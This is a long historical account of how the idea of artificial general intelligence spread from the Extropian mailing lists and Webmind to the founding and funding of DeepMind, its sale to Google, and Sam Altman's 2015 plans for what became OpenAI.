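# How DeepMind and OpenAI were founded to build artificial general intelligence, and how the idea spread among technology founders

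## What artificial general intelligence meant before companies pursued it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build such a machine, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 for the same purpose. Most AI researchers at the time thought the goal eccentric or worse. By the mid-2020s the largest technology companies had adopted it, and observers disagree about why. Some credit research results, some credit the people who warned that AGI would be dangerous, and others cite the founders' fear that a rival would build it first. Critics hold that AGI is a myth that benefits the people selling it. Before these companies existed,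 a few people kept the idea going through the 1990s and 2000s, at first without a common name for it.

### The basic terms

The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, which is built for one task or a few. A program that plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins may do its task better than any person and be useless for anything else. According to *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, a general system differs from narrow AI in that it would learn new skills efficiently and apply what it learned in one setting to another, without retraining for each task.

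Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who expect AGI expect superintelligence soon after. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, gave their reasons in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where he concluded that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it. A machine that reasons as well as a person does not get tired, and it has direct access to databases and fast calculation. Its owners can make as many copies as their factories allow, without putting each one through twenty years of schooling. Its electronic parts also pass signals about a million times faster than neurons do.

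If machines can do engineering, they can work on better machines, which can then work on even better ones. The singularity is the supposed point at which this loop makes change too fast for people to predict or steer. Gubrud took the term from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer.

People usually hold these ideas together, but a person can accept one and doubt the next. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, expected human-level machines by 2029 and a singularity only in 2045. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel tells Liron Shapira that he accepted the first date but told Kurzweil the second was too late, because a human-level machine could rewrite its own code and build itself new hardware.

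### Why the goal needed a name of its own

The field's founders already used "artificial intelligence" to mean general intelligence in machines. John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the phrase in a 1955 funding application. MIT Technology Review reports that they proposed to make machines use language, form concepts and solve problems "now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) writes that human-level intelligence clearly inspired the field at the start, and thinks it drew in most researchers for the first sixty years.

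Early researchers pursued general intelligence by working on particular problems, such as chess. According to a 1983 history quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing except play chess, and building it had not led to the broader understanding of the mind that had justified the work.

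According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who reacted against projects like Deep Blue and wanted to return to the field's original goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. Thirty years later, he shared these researchers' complaint, saying that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

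Not everyone in the field accepted this history. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that the new term was "a pejorative". It implied that only some researchers were doing meaningful work, and Bryson points out that many of the supposedly limited projects, including game-playing, later advanced machine intelligence. If Brooks is right about what drew people into the field, many researchers working on narrow problems presumably also hoped to build general intelligence but did not say so in their papers.

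### The Extropians and Webmind

The people who did discuss the idea openly found each other mostly by email. Their main meeting place was a mailing list run by the Extropians, a strongly libertarian movement of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits). In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) traces the movement to the magazine *Extropy*, started in 1988 when Max More and T.O. Morrow produced fifty copies of the first issue. The mailing list followed in 1991. Goertzel counts Minsky, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec among the movement's well-known figures, and describes Eliezer Yudkowsky as one of its more interesting young members.

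The list covered life extension, nanotechnology and uploading minds into computers, but even there only a minority were interested in AGI. Goertzel told Shapira that most members expected upgraded humans to stay in charge. Perhaps a tenth, including Goertzel and Yudkowsky, thought human intelligence was far below the limit that physics allows. That disagreement led to a stricter list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", which was meant for people whom no future possibility could shock. Goertzel, a self-described anarcho-socialist, found the Extropians' politics annoying but stayed because "it was the only place to go".

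In August 1997, Yudkowsky joined a thread on the list in which Nicholas Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, had argued that the first power to master nanotechnology might well take over the world. Yudkowsky's worry was that the technology would spread. If more than a hundred parties had it, he wrote, "We'd be doomed." At the time, he proposed AI as the way forward. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program of modest intelligence that could make itself smarter by modifying its own code, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to pursue it. He began warning against AGI only later.

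Meanwhile, Goertzel and his partners had started a company, incorporated in August 1997 as Intelligenesis Corporation and later renamed Webmind. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, written a week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) describes its task as creating and selling "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". The program's design treated a mind as a collection of small software agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. The seed money would last only a few months, so the founders planned to rely on income from a simpler product built from parts of the unfinished system. This software would read the news and combine it with numerical formulas to predict the financial markets.

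It sold slowly, but the dot-com boom kept the company alive. A *Wall Street Journal* column brought in money from wealthy readers. One of the company's venture capitalists used to tell prospective investors that they would either get very rich or have taken part in "a really interesting swindle", and that either way they would have something to talk about at parties. Goertzel thought that only a few of the backers understood the project. The rest, he wrote, were betting on clever people doing something that looked exciting during a bubble. When the bubble burst, the money stopped, and Webmind shut down on 2 April 2001 with its thinking machine unfinished.

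Webmind was founded thirteen years before DeepMind to build general intelligence, and had a narrower product to bring in revenue. Shane Legg was one of its employees. Webmind's history shows that during a boom investors would fund the idea without seeing results, and that they could stop quickly, but it is little evidence of whether AGI was feasible.

### How the term arose

Gubrud's 1997 paper contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". The paper is mainly about molecular manufacturing, the idea of tiny machines that build things atom by atom and copy themselves. Gubrud argues that such machines, or advanced AI, could set off an arms race too fast to control. By artificial general intelligence he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and able to replace people in essentially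 any industrial or military operation. It did not matter to him whether they were conscious, as long as they could do work such as running a mine or a factory, or planning a battle.

The phrase did not catch on at the time. It came up again around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, a former Webmind executive, were editing a collection of papers by people who still wanted to build machines that think. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he knew this was too controversial and emailed friends for something better. He also thought it was unfair, because he was doing narrow work himself, on genetic data for instance, and considered that a different kind of real AI. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel did not love but preferred to the alternatives.

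In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel says that either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur in the email discussion, proposed the term, and that both may believe they invented it. Legg has described proposing it to Goertzel, and Goertzel's written account names only Legg, so the usual credit to Legg is probably right. Pei Wang, a former Webmind researcher, preferred "general artificial intelligence", but the others rejected it because of how "GAI" would sound. Gubrud's earlier use of the term came to light only after the book was published.

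The obvious alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using. Goertzel gives two objections to it. First, the opposite of strong is weak, and it seemed needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil instead contrasted "strong" with "narrow", but those words are not opposites. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else. John Searle used it for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer running the right program really has a mind. "AGI" avoided the question of whether a computer could have a mind. It also recalled the "g factor", or general intelligence, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

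According to the publisher's record, Springer issued Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in hardcover on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007, and as an ebook on 17 January 2007, although Goertzel has repeatedly dated the book to 2005 and other writers give 2007. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) say that the body of work they collected had never had a name and that they now "christen it". They distinguish it from ordinary AI research by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term".

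### Conferences, and a poor reputation

Goertzel thinks conferences kept the term "artificial general intelligence" from being forgotten after it appeared as a book title. He helped run a workshop in 2006, and Goertzel and Wang (2007), in *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, presented its papers as proof that the topic was fit for serious science. From 2008 he also helped run an annual AGI conference. The organisers often timed it to coincide with the big academic AI meetings, and more students came each year. Goertzel is not a neutral judge of his own conference, but using a term at a meeting every year is a plausible way to keep it alive.

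Between Webmind's closure and the book's publication, Goertzel also did some work for Clarium Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund. He told MIT Technology Review that he spent a day trying to "drum AGI into" Thiel's head. At the time, Thiel was also hearing from Yudkowsky that AGI would kill everybody.

Most researchers held the idea in very low regard. Legg has said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that when DeepMind started in 2010 its founders still met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group, remembers thinking the idea was loony. Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, has said AGI used to be "a dirty word". The same magazine collected all these recollections after AGI had become respectable, and early supporters have some reason to remember the scorn as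 worse than it was. Ng has no such reason, however, and a remark from the period also suggests that the idea had been widely dismissed. In *Foresight with peripheral vision*, written as the conference approached its second year, J. Storrs Hall saw progress in the fact that Goertzel was "no longer laughed off the stage" at mainstream meetings. Pei Wang's introduction to the field, Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes human-level AI in those years as less taboo but "still far from popular".

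### A field of study or a thing to build

Legg had no exact definition in mind when he proposed the name, and saw no need for one. He told MIT Technology Review that he thought of AGI at the time "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". The loose label suited a book title because it could cover contributors who disagreed about how to build a thinking machine. Treating AGI as a field also meant that nobody had to say what would count as achieving it.

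A company that promises to build AGI has to define it, or at least others will ask it to. When Legg and his DeepMind colleagues surveyed the definitions in use, they found that some required a machine that could learn, others one that could make money, and others one with a body. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI by performance at economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, proposed grading systems by performance, generality and autonomy instead of setting a single threshold. ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI" on this scale, though Scientific American noted that the proposal does not specify which tasks should determine the grade. More recently, Legg has defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*,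 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this changed the standard the two of them had publicly discussed a year earlier. Ng made a more general point in *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, writing that redefining the term might be the easiest way to achieve AGI.

*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, argues that the competing definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values. If so, more careful wording will not reconcile them. By 2025 the definition also mattered financially. Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI* describes a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft that depended on what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI.

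### Main events

- 1997: Gubrud uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on nanotechnology and war. Goertzel and partners incorporate the company later called Webmind.
- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute.
- 2001: Webmind closes on 2 April.
- About 2002: Legg suggests "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Springer publishes in November 2006.
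- 2008: The annual AGI conferences begin.
- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, and Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Altman, Musk, Sutskever and others found OpenAI.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, with its own definition of AGI.
- 2023: Microsoft researchers report "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4.
- October 2025: OpenAI and Microsoft revise their agreement, including the terms that depend on AGI.

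### Main people

- Mark Gubrud: author of the first known text to use the phrase, in 1997.
- Ben Goertzel: founder of Webmind, who spread the term through his book and conferences.
- Shane Legg: former Webmind employee who suggested the term to Goertzel, and co-founder of DeepMind.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky: co-founder of the Singularity Institute, first a would-be builder of AGI and then its best-known opponent.
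- Nick Bostrom: Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book took the warnings to a wide audience.
- Demis Hassabis: co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind.
- Mustafa Suleyman: co-founder of DeepMind.
- Peter Thiel: investor who gave early money to the Singularity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI.
- Elon Musk: co-founder and early funder of OpenAI.
- Sam Altman: co-founder of OpenAI and later its chief executive.
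- Ilya Sutskever: co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024.

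## How DeepMind was founded to build AGI

### Legg's route to London

Shane Legg was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil's book about computers overtaking people. He concluded that there was an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. In 2023, Legg told TIME that he had made this prediction more than two decades earlier and still held it. He acted on it in 2003, two years after Webmind closed, by starting a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland.

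His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had described a perfect general agent mathematically and named it AIXI. The agent considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward in the long run. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but it gave researchers an exact description of general intelligence that they could try to approximate.

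Legg had suggested the name AGI without defining it, but in Lugano he and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To measure this ability, they considered every environment that a computer program could generate and the reward that the agent could expect to earn in each. They multiplied each reward by 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and added up the results. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. A machine that plays superb chess but can do nothing else scores poorly, because it earns almost no reward in other environments. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

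Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, and it won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. This connected him to Yudkowsky's organisation two years before he looked for investors. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he also did postdoctoral work in finance in Lugano and held a research position at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London (UCL). He met Demis Hassabis in London in 2009.

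### Hassabis and Suleyman

Hassabis had become interested in machine intelligence through games. *DeepMind and Google* (2019), by Hal Hodson in *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843*, is the fullest early account of his career. Hassabis grew up in north London, learned chess at four and by thirteen was the second-best player in the world for his age. As a teenager he programmed *Theme Park*, a game about running an amusement park, and it sold 15 million copies. In the summer of 1997, a few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player.

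Hassabis started his first company, the game studio Elixir, in 1998. It put most of its effort into *Republic: The Revolution*, which was supposed to simulate an entire eastern European state with about a million individual citizens. The game released in 2003 covered a single city, and the studio closed in April 2005. Sebastian Mallaby, in his 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, blames Hassabis's leadership. Engineers learned that he would not accept "no" for an answer, so they told him that impossible things were possible, which made him more confident. Hassabis has since said that a leader can "over-inspire people".

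He then went to UCL for a doctorate in neuroscience. His best-known finding there was that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences, which suggests that the brain uses some of the same mechanisms for memory and imagination. In 2018, a team of Australian researchers questioned his doctoral findings. Charles Matthews, who ran a Go tournament that Hassabis entered as a student, told Hodson that all this followed a plan, and that Hassabis founded Elixir only to learn how to manage people. That account is probably too simple, because Hassabis was unlikely to spend five years trying to simulate a million citizens if he only wanted management experience. By 2009, he had run a company and knew a good deal about the brain.

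Mustafa Suleyman had no technical training. He was a friend of the Hassabis family, closest to Demis's younger brother. He had dropped out of Oxford at nineteen and helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. Later he worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems. Hassabis reportedly suggested the idea of DeepMind to him over a game of poker. Suleyman's negotiating experience proved useful when the company ran short of money, and again when it was for sale.

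### Why a company, and why London

Hassabis and Legg were both researchers at UCL and could have tried to pursue AGI there. AGI's poor reputation was one obstacle, because a panel of experts has to approve a university grant, while a start-up needs only one rich investor who disagrees with the experts. A company could also hire dozens of researchers to work full time on one programme that Hassabis chose, without teaching or applying for grants. By 2013 DeepMind had about fifty researchers. Several people told Hodson that freedom from the pressures of academia was one of DeepMind's main attractions.

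Hassabis wanted something close to a research institute, but he was going to fund it with venture capital. Venture capital funds usually have to return money to their own investors within about ten years, and nobody could promise AGI by then.

Hassabis also refused to move DeepMind to California. Thiel at first wanted the company to relocate to Silicon Valley, and Hassabis had to talk him out of it. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Hassabis said he knew that Britain had the talent and that American companies were overlooking it, so DeepMind would have the field to itself "for about four or five years". He admitted that patriotism also played some part. Staying in London was unusual for a technology company seeking American investors, though *Book Review*, an essay about Mallaby's biography on the Substack newsletter Millicosm, mocks the idea that it was daring, given that the city has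 ten million people and is a centre of world finance.

### The Singularity Summit of August 2010

Few investors would consider funding AGI. Peter Thiel was an obvious candidate because he paid for the Singularity Summit, the annual conference that he, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute had started in 2006. In his 2009 talk there, Thiel said he worried more about the singularity coming too late than about a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the summit.

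Hassabis gave his talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", in a conference hall beside San Francisco Bay. Other talks had titles such as "Replacing Our Bodies" and "AI against Aging". Hodson writes that Hassabis hesitated before saying "AGI" aloud. His opening slide carried a logo with the name DeepMind, which nobody had mentioned in public before.

Hassabis began the talk with two existing approaches to building AGI, both of which he thought were mistaken. In symbolic AI, researchers tried to write down all the rules a thinking system would need. Hassabis argued that the mind's workings are too subtle to describe this way, and the method had disappointed people for decades. Other researchers wanted to copy the brain's physical network in a computer. Hassabis thought this was far too big a job and aimed at the wrong level, like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining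 a computer's transistors.

Hassabis proposed a middle approach, which was to borrow the general methods the brain uses to process information. Brain scanning had recently made these methods easier to study in living people. His main example was that the brain appears to replay experiences during sleep and draw general principles from them. He wanted AI researchers to build systems that learn in a similar way, and DeepMind later used a form of replay in its program that learned to play Atari games. Neuroscience gave Hassabis a reason to prefer some research directions, but it did not come close to providing a design for a thinking machine.

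The real purpose of the trip was to talk to Thiel. According to the Millicosm *Book Review*, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both of them to Thiel. Hassabis had his own plan for the conversation, so he might have reached Thiel some other way. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI race (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), places the meeting at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco townhouse.

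Hassabis expected to have about a minute with Thiel, in a room full of people with companies to pitch. He had read up on Thiel and knew that he had played chess as a junior. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said, according to the newspaper's account, quoted by Business Insider. He talked about why chess is such a good game instead of describing his company. A bishop and a knight are usually valued at three points each, but they move in completely different ways. Hassabis argued that the game's creative tension comes from positions where a player trades one for the other. Thiel had not thought of chess that way, and he invited Hassabis to come back the next day with Legg and Suleyman.

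At that second meeting, the three founders pitched the company. Within a few months, Thiel agreed to invest. According to Hodson, Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010, three months after he had shown its logo at the Summit. The company's first office was in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL.

### The motto and the pitch

DeepMind's stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The motto does not mention AGI, and a reader without background might have expected a neuroscience laboratory or a software company. The wording was also useful for hiring academics, many of whom would have laughed at an explicit goal of building AGI.

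By Mallaby's account, Hassabis was always open with investors that the goal was general intelligence and that it could take decades. His business plan, according to Hodson, was to design games to pay for the research. Webmind had also planned to support itself with a simpler product, and it had one to sell. DeepMind raised more than $50 million before 2014 without releasing anything, so its investors were evidently paying for the research and the people doing it.

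DeepMind did not use the motto to hide its interest in AGI. Hassabis had put AGI in the title of a talk at a public conference, although most of that audience already believed in it. The motto's larger omission was the danger of AGI, which Hassabis and Legg discussed freely with investors, job applicants and anyone from LessWrong who asked.

### The first investors

DeepMind initially raised about £2 million, of which Thiel invested £1.4 million, or 70%. Business Insider, following The New York Times, gives his investment as about $2.25 million, which is the same sum at the late-2010 exchange rate of roughly $1.60 to the pound. Some later articles say $1.85 million, apparently because they converted the pounds at roughly the 2020 exchange rate. Business Insider describes the deal as one of Thiel's first outside the Silicon Valley orbit.

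Thiel invested through Founders Fund, his venture capital firm. Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, joined DeepMind's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded work on the dangers of AI, invested through his own fund in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Writers often name him as one of the original backers, but he has said that his fund missed the first round.

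DeepMind's third funding round nearly failed. The company wanted to raise $65 million, with the largest share coming from Founders Fund, but Nosek called Hassabis and Suleyman to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead the round. Suleyman turned to Solina Chau, whose firm Horizons Ventures invested the money of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Chau had wanted to invest more than the $2.5 million she was earlier offered, and she now put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund contributed $9.2 million to stay on good terms, and the round closed at a little over $25 million.

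*Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Mallaby's biography, reports that by late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing further because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understands the first reason but finds the second "bizarre", and it does conflict with Legg's memories of eye-rolling at conferences. Thiel may have been thinking of machine learning in general. In 2012 a Google network had learned on its own to recognise cats in YouTube videos, and the large companies had started to hire people with the skills DeepMind needed. AGI was still an eccentric goal, but the methods were becoming popular, which might well have put off an investor who likes to bet against the crowd.

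### Musk and the lunch at SpaceX

Elon Musk became involved through Nosek, whom he knew from PayPal. Musk met Hassabis at the factory of his rocket company, SpaceX, in Hawthorne, California. As the story usually goes, Musk explained over lunch that he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that a rogue AI could follow people there. Musk had not considered this, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

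Musk gives his own version in his *Complaint* (2024), which opened his lawsuit against OpenAI in a San Francisco court. In it, the two men discuss the greatest threats facing society, and Hassabis stresses the dangers of advanced AI. The complaint doesn't mention Mars. It also omits Musk's investment in DeepMind, which would have complicated a passage about how much the company alarmed him. The two versions still agree on the main point, that Hassabis warned Musk about AGI before Musk invested in his AGI company.

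The date of the lunch is less certain. Musk says that he met Hassabis in 2012 and that they talked at the factory "on or about this time". Keach Hagey, in her biography of Sam Altman, implies 2013. Musk's lawyers were writing more than ten years later, in a case where it helped him to have worried about AGI early, so their date deserves some caution. However, according to the same document, Musk argued with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about the dangers of AI during 2013, and learned at the end of that year that Google planned to buy DeepMind. The meeting and the investment fit more easily before these events if the lunch took place in 2012. "On or about this time" could also mean that the two men first met in 2012 and had lunch early the next year.

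The complaint repeats a report that, after meeting with Hassabis, one DeepMind investor remarked that the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot Hassabis on the spot. The remark was presumably a joke, but it suggests that at least one investor thought AGI was both possible and dangerous.

### What the founders said about danger

In 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old, Legg answered questions about the risks of AI from Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member with the username XiXiDu. Kruel was emailing scientists to find out what experts in the field thought (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided that no global catastrophe interrupted progress.

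Kruel also asked Legg how likely it was that badly made AI would lead to human extinction. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, Legg answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that wanted to get rid of people would do it efficiently. He also said that extinction "will probably occur" eventually and that technology will probably play a part, but he was thinking of periods as long as a million years. People have quoted this remark misleadingly, for example in NZEDGE's summary of a 2017 Business Insider profile.

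Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. Yet he was helping to run a company that was trying to build AGI, and one of his answers partly explains why. Kruel had asked whether researchers should work out how to make AGI provably safe before they built it. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky" until they had something more concrete to study. A commenter objected, correctly, that people can study a range of possible designs without building one. Legg's argument is a stronger case for research into how AGI might work than for a company whose purpose is to make it.

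He also worried about competition. He thought too few people were aware of the risk, but that more awareness might make matters worse. If large companies or governments began "to secretly panic", they could start an arms race. He thought much more money should go into reducing the risk, but doubted that money alone would help much, because the subject would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes.

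Legg's answer about milestones sounds like a description of DeepMind's research plan. He said AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and use what it learned in one game to play another. DeepMind was then starting work on programs that learned games from the picture on the screen. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, language and movement, nearly all of it learned.

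Legg told TIME that when he interviewed job applicants, he would talk about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking well beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. The interviews warned applicants about the risks. They must also have filtered out people who thought AGI was nonsense, and perhaps some who thought it too dangerous to build, so the staff would have agreed about the goal more than AI researchers in general did.

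Hassabis instead wanted to address the danger by bringing the best researchers into a single team. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared the belief, common in that circle, that AGI would be safest if one careful group developed it. He sometimes talked about gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre. This was easier to imagine in 2010 because hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI.

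### The sale to Google

By 2013 Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Musk had boasted to Page about his investment in DeepMind, which possibly prompted Google's interest.

Accounts differ on whether Hassabis had to sell DeepMind. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and did not need Google, while Mallaby writes that it had just missed its fundraising target by $40 million. Hodson relied on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis declined to speak to him. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and gives the amount from each investor, so his account is probably closer to the truth, although Hassabis also had more chance to shape it. DeepMind could have carried on for a while, but Hassabis would have had to do much more fundraising, which he disliked.

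Page also made a good case that to build AGI independently, as Hassabis wanted to, he would first have to spend most of his career building up the necessary computing power, which Google already had. The LessWrong reviewer thinks this decided the matter, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though it was hard, which nobody had shown in 2013.

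Facebook offered a lower price per share than Google, though its bid is often described as the higher one. It made up for the lower price with large bonuses for the founders, so the offer may have been better for Hassabis and worse for his investors. Over dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, Hassabis talked with him about AI, then brought up virtual reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as excited about those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand why AI mattered more than the other technologies, and turned him down. Zuckerberg has since said, apparently without resentment, that Hassabis used him to get a better deal from Google.

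Musk and Nosek tried to stop the sale by raising the money to buy DeepMind themselves, and they made a last effort to dissuade Hassabis in an hour-long call. Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". According to Mallaby, no formal offer reached DeepMind's board, though some accounts describe a rival bid that Hassabis rejected. Thiel was no longer willing to invest heavily, so Musk and Nosek probably could not have raised enough money to compete with Google.

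Suleyman handled much of the negotiation. He avoided naming a price and talked first about research budgets, hiring and independence. Google's negotiator, Don Harrison, proposed to pay about $10 million for each of DeepMind's thirty to forty main researchers, or $300 million to $400 million in total. The founders, backed by Facebook's interest, answered that the company was worth nearly twice that. They also obtained promises about safety and military use, including a promise to set up an ethics board.

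News of the deal came out on 26 January 2014. Efrati (2014) reported that day, in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, that Google was paying more than $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million and Mallaby $650 million, both consistent with Efrati's minimum. Hodson and Mallaby may differ because they counted retention payments differently, since Hodson mentions that the founders and early employees would receive some payments only if they stayed.

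Hodson puts the return for Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000%. A return of that size on the first £2 million would be about £100 million, roughly a quarter of the purchase price. Hassabis's shares were probably worth about the same.

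## How OpenAI was founded

### Altman's early posts about AI

In February 2014, a month after the news of Google's deal to buy DeepMind, Sam Altman published a blog post called "AI". Altman was 28 and worked at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that gives start-ups money and advice in exchange for shares. He became its president that year. In the post, he rejected chess as an example of machine intelligence because computers play it without intuition, by searching a huge number of possibilities very quickly. He also wondered whether people should want conscious machines at all. The best outcome he could think of was that computers would "get really good at doing" and humans would get really good at thinking.

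The future Altman hoped for in 2014 did not require AGI, since a machine with general intelligence would do the thinking as well. By early 2015 he was more worried, and he wrote a two-part post, "Machine intelligence", about why people should fear the technology and what they should do about it. In it he called for regulation. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, which reposts both parts, ranks them among the clearest explanations of AGI's dangers by anyone at an AGI company. Altman has since said that Yudkowsky played a part in the decision to start OpenAI, and the posts suggest that Altman was already taking warnings about AGI seriously.

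### The emails of May and June 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that it could recruit many of the fifty best people in the field. Under his proposal, a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

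Although Altman worried about the dangers of AI, his model was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That project began with the fear that an enemy would get the bomb first, and Altman's reasoning was similar. He took it as settled that somebody would build AI, so the only question was who. He did not discuss whether a second serious project would make the first one hurry. Shane Legg had worried in 2011 that an arms race could start in roughly this way.

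Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) summarises the plan, which became an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Altman thought the safest future was a "distributed" one, with AI in the hands of many people. Seven to ten researchers would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. They would get shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

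The plan was to let many people use AI but leave the hardest decisions about it to five rich men. Altman evidently thought this was safer than leaving those decisions to Google, but he did not explain why.

He also mentioned a public letter calling for regulation. He wanted to release it once the lab was running, when he could present it as the thoughts of someone already building the technology, and he offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

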